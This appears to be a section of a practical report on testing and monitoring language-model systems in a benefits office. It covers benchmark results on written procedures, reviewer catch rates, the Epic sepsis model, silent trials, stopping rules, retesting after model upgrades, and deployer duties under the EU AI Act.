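*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such procedures help. It tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without procedures written by people. Each combination attempted each task three times. Procedures raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but agents using them still failed about half the time. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. In office work, the rate rose from 40.5% to 53.0%.

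On 13 of the 87 tasks, the procedures made results worse, by up to 7.4 points. One of the two worst-affected tasks was scheduling blocks of exams. From the records of these runs, Li and colleagues concluded that some procedures required a needlessly elaborate method, some replaced a better approach the model would have taken on its own, and some led it to use software it couldn't debug. But each task had only 54 runs in each condition, so a drop of 7.4 points is four fewer successes, and some of the 13 declines could be due to chance. The gains on the tasks that benefited most averaged 67 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

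Compact and standard-length procedures added 19.0 and 21.5 points, but comprehensive ones added only 0.7. An office that pastes its whole training handbook into the system may therefore gain almost nothing. However, different tasks came with different procedures, so the tasks with long ones may have been harder to help with.

When the model wrote its own procedures, scores were 8 to 12 points lower than with no procedure in the three combinations where the researchers tried this, while human-written procedures raised scores by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never found the instructions it had written, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but confidently worded. These results are what one would expect if a procedure helps by supplying something the model lacks.

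A good appeals procedure for the benefits office might fit on one page: find the date of the decision, count the days allowed, and put the deadline in the first paragraph. It should also identify the cases it doesn't cover, since the harmful procedures in SkillsBench typically prescribed a single method without specifying when to use something simpler.

### Changing the model or the work

Some steps don't need a language model. A calculator that applies the income deductions will do the sum the same way every time, and planning software similarly helped models on TravelPlanner. The office still has to test whether the model passes the right figures to the calculator.

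Further training adjusts the model's parameters using examples of the work done well. It suits a weakness that recurs across many cases, such as letters that are always too hard to read. It is a poor way to store county phone numbers, because someone would have to retrain the model whenever a number changed. Training for one purpose can also damage a skill the model already had, as happened in the small networks that Tsiokos studied.

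Switching to a model that has the missing knowledge may be the easiest repair. But a model with less knowledge can be the better choice when the system has good documents. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge that seldom guess may suit systems with search, because they identify when a search is needed. They give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

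Narrowing the task is the most dependable remedy, because a gap does no harm if the model is never asked about it. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* describes a hospital's trial of a small model that drafted messages about bladder cancer treatment for nurses to check. The model was relatively useful for routine education and for explaining some structured pathology findings. Messages about biomarkers, the meaning of pathology risks, and symptoms that might be side effects of treatment still depended on nurses, with doctors or pathologists as backup. The trial used invented cases at one hospital, so other hospitals might divide the work between model and staff differently.

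The benefits office could keep using the system for questions about income, where it passes 95% of test cases, and send questions about immigrants' eligibility, where it passes 50%, to a specialist. This works only if the office can sort the questions correctly. If the sorting misses one in five questions about immigrants, the clients who asked them will still get unreliable answers, so the office needs to test the sorting too.

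### How much can reviewers catch?

A reviewer could in principle catch any kind of error, but review can fall far short of that in practice. When the caseworkers in Los Angeles saw a wrong suggestion, about four in five of their final answers were wrong.

Court cases provide evidence from real use. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Inexperience can't explain all of them, since *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. A miss rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody records the false citations that lawyers catch before filing.

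They do suggest two ways review can fail. A reviewer may read a draft carefully and believe it, as many of the caseworkers evidently did, or may not check it at all. In October 2026, a federal court considered filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. An office can make skipped checks less likely by having reviewers open the rule behind each draft and record the page, but this won't help if a reviewer misreads the page the same way the model did.

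Shorter drafts also help, because every claim takes time to check. In the 2024 tests, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which partly explains why more of Westlaw's answers contained at least one error.

The office can measure its own reviewers by mixing drafts it knows are wrong into their queue, as long as it removes any they approve before a client sees them. If the reviewers catch 20 of 50, their catch rate is 40%, plus or minus 14 points. At that rate, they would miss 150 of the 250 wrong drafts a month that come from gaps. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would cut this to 90 if the two made their mistakes independently. The real number would probably be higher, because an error that fools one caseworker is likely to fool another. If a second check doubles the cost of reviewing, it may be a better use of the money to stop using the system for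 the topics it handles worst.

### A lesson from sepsis alerts

Hospitals have already seen the risk of relying on a developer's figures. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model sold by Epic, a medical-records software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It is a simple statistical model, not a language model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the Epic model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays, in 7% of which the patient developed sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The Epic model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

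*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases in that study and that 12% of its alerts were right. Among 1,000 such patients, 70 would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 23 of them, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

Epic's calculations may have been correct. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepted Epic's analysis but not its definition of when sepsis begins, which relied on billing codes. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a hospital couldn't have learned how well the model would work for its own patients from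 Epic's results or another hospital's.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals could tune to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site. The study can't separate the effect of local tuning from that of the new design.

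Even the improved model needed different alert thresholds at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first site had used the second's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff still faced many false alarms. The researchers recommend that each institution test the model locally.

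### From silent trial to wider use

The four health systems had kept the old version running in the background after the new one took over the alerts, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. A new system can also run in the background before anyone relies on it. In this silent trial, or shadow deployment, the system processes real cases, but nobody acts on its answers.

A silent trial tests the system on the real mix of work. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that live cases can differ from old records in important ways, such as how staff collect the data. For the benefits office, a month-long silent trial would cover all 10,000 queries as they arrive. Caseworkers could then grade a random sample of the system's drafts alongside the replies clients received.

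Doctors have tested various kinds of model by hiding the predictions from clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial in 2024 at a children's hospital, where a model predicted how long heart patients would stay. The researchers could compare its predictions for 1,052 admissions with the actual lengths of stay, knowing that the predictions had not influenced anyone's decisions.

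The evidence for language models is thinner. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choice of antibiotics with doctors' choices in 493 hospital admissions. The model's choices agreed more closely with prescribing rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, and it made fewer unjustified moves to broad-spectrum antibiotics. The researchers call this "shadow-mode", but they used past admissions at one hospital, so they did not test the model on live work. They also measured agreement with rules, not whether patients recovered, and they recommend a live silent trial as the next step.

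A silent trial can't show how people will react to the system, so the next stage is a limited pilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* recommends a pilot in which clinicians make the final decision, followed by a randomised trial. A benefits office might start by having three experienced caseworkers use the system for questions about income, and compare their error rate and time per query with those of colleagues working without it.

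A pilot that only asks users what they think will leave out the most important result, which is how often the model is wrong. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at the start and end of a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic. In both surveys, about nine in ten respondents used the model. They valued the time it saved and worried about hallucinations. But only 20 people answered the first survey and 17 the second, and the surveys couldn't measure the model's error rate. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers' trust in a chatbot had almost nothing to do with its accuracy, so an office shouldn't treat satisfaction as a substitute for counting errors.

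These stages also delay any improvement the system would bring. If it would prevent 100 errors a month, 100 avoidable errors happen during each month of silent running. A few weeks may be enough for a system that drafts appointment letters, which staff can correct easily. A system that affects whether a family gets benefits needs a longer trial, especially if its test results were close to the pass mark. Researchers haven't settled how to run such trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that healthcare has no formal guidance for them.

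### Sampling, corrections and stopping

Once the whole office uses the system, caseworkers' corrections are a free record of its errors. Each entry should include the draft, the change, the reason for it, and the versions of the model and manual used. If most corrections in one week concern the same form, the office has probably found a gap.

The record contains only the errors that someone caught. If corrections fall from 50 a week to 25, the system may have improved, or reviewers may have started approving drafts without reading them. The office therefore also has to grade a random sample of the replies it sent, including those nobody changed.

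The office should decide in advance what would make it pause the system. Suppose the system's drafts normally have an error rate of 8% and the office can tolerate 13%. The office could have an experienced caseworker grade 100 random drafts each week, and pause the system if 16 or more are wrong. At the normal error rate, chance alone would cause a pause about once in three years. If the rate jumped to 20%, there would be an 87% chance of a pause in the first week. A smaller rise, to 14%, could easily go unnoticed for several weeks, so the office should also add the weekly results together.

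A weekly sample will miss rare disasters, and these need conditions of their own. The office could pause a topic after:

- one reply that wrongly tells an eligible family not to apply;
- one invented deadline that reaches a client;
- two complaints in a month about the same kind of error;
- any change to a client's record that nobody approved.

Pausing the system is practical only if caseworkers can still do the work without it. An office that has let half its specialists go may be unable to pause it, even with clear rules for doing so.

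### When to test again

A provider's new model can be worse at a particular job than an older one. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

The results from Das and colleagues show that the same upgrade can help one system and harm another. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 reduced the share of GDPR answers with unsupported claims from 30.9% to 20.1% when the system searched by keywords, but raised it from 20.1% to 36.2% when it searched by meaning. GPT-5 wrote longer answers, which gave it more chances to make unsupported claims, but the share of individual claims without support also rose, from 3.0% to 5.6%. An office whose system searched by meaning would have got worse answers if it had upgraded because of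 GPT-5's better benchmark scores.

When a new version comes out, the office should run it on the same cases as the old one and check which results changed, as well as comparing the totals. Suppose the new version fixes 20 cases and breaks eight, five of which concern appeal deadlines. The new version is clearly better overall, but the office might keep the old one for appeals until the problem is fixed. If the provider lets customers choose a fixed version, the office can switch when it is ready. Otherwise, running a few dozen cases every week can help the office catch unannounced changes early.

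The deployer causes some changes to the system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists adjusted prompts and changing document collections, alongside new model versions, as reasons why a single test before release isn't enough. Adding even one helpful sentence to the system's instructions counts as a change.

Sometimes the work changes while the system stays the same. In the office's earlier test, the system passed 95% of questions about income, 50% of those about immigrants' eligibility and 83% overall. If a new law raised the share of questions about immigrants from 5% to 15%, and the share about income fell from 60% to 50%, the overall rate would drop to 78.5%. The office can calculate this from its existing results, as long as the new questions are like the old ones. Questions about the new law itself would need new test cases.

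A change in the rules also makes the answer key wrong. The federal government adjusts SNAP's income limits every October, so a test with last year's key would pass a system that still used the old limits and fail one that used the new ones. Someone has to update the key before rerunning the test.

Testing on a regular schedule catches changes that nobody realised would affect the system, such as a gradual shift in what clients ask. How often to test is largely a matter of judgement, because there is little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found in healthcare. Four full tests a year at $2,500 each would cost the example office $10,000, the same as one month of errors from gaps. A small office might run one full test a year and rely on weekly samples in between.

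### What EU law will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act places duties on both providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules to caseworkers might fall outside the list. In May 2026, the European Commission released draft guidelines to help organisations tell whether a system is high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

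The text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it;
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities;
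- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

Public authorities must also register their use, and may not use a listed system that is missing from the EU's database. VDE, a German technology association, explains that public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Banks and insurers must do the same for some uses, such as credit checks and pricing life insurance.

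Article 26 sets no pass mark and doesn't explicitly require a deployer to test a system on its own cases. But an office with no test results, samples or record of corrections would have little basis for deciding when a system has become risky enough to suspend.

These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, and replacing the underlying model might count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if nobody changes them.

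Deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account what the staff know and whom the system will affect. The July amendment clarifies that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.
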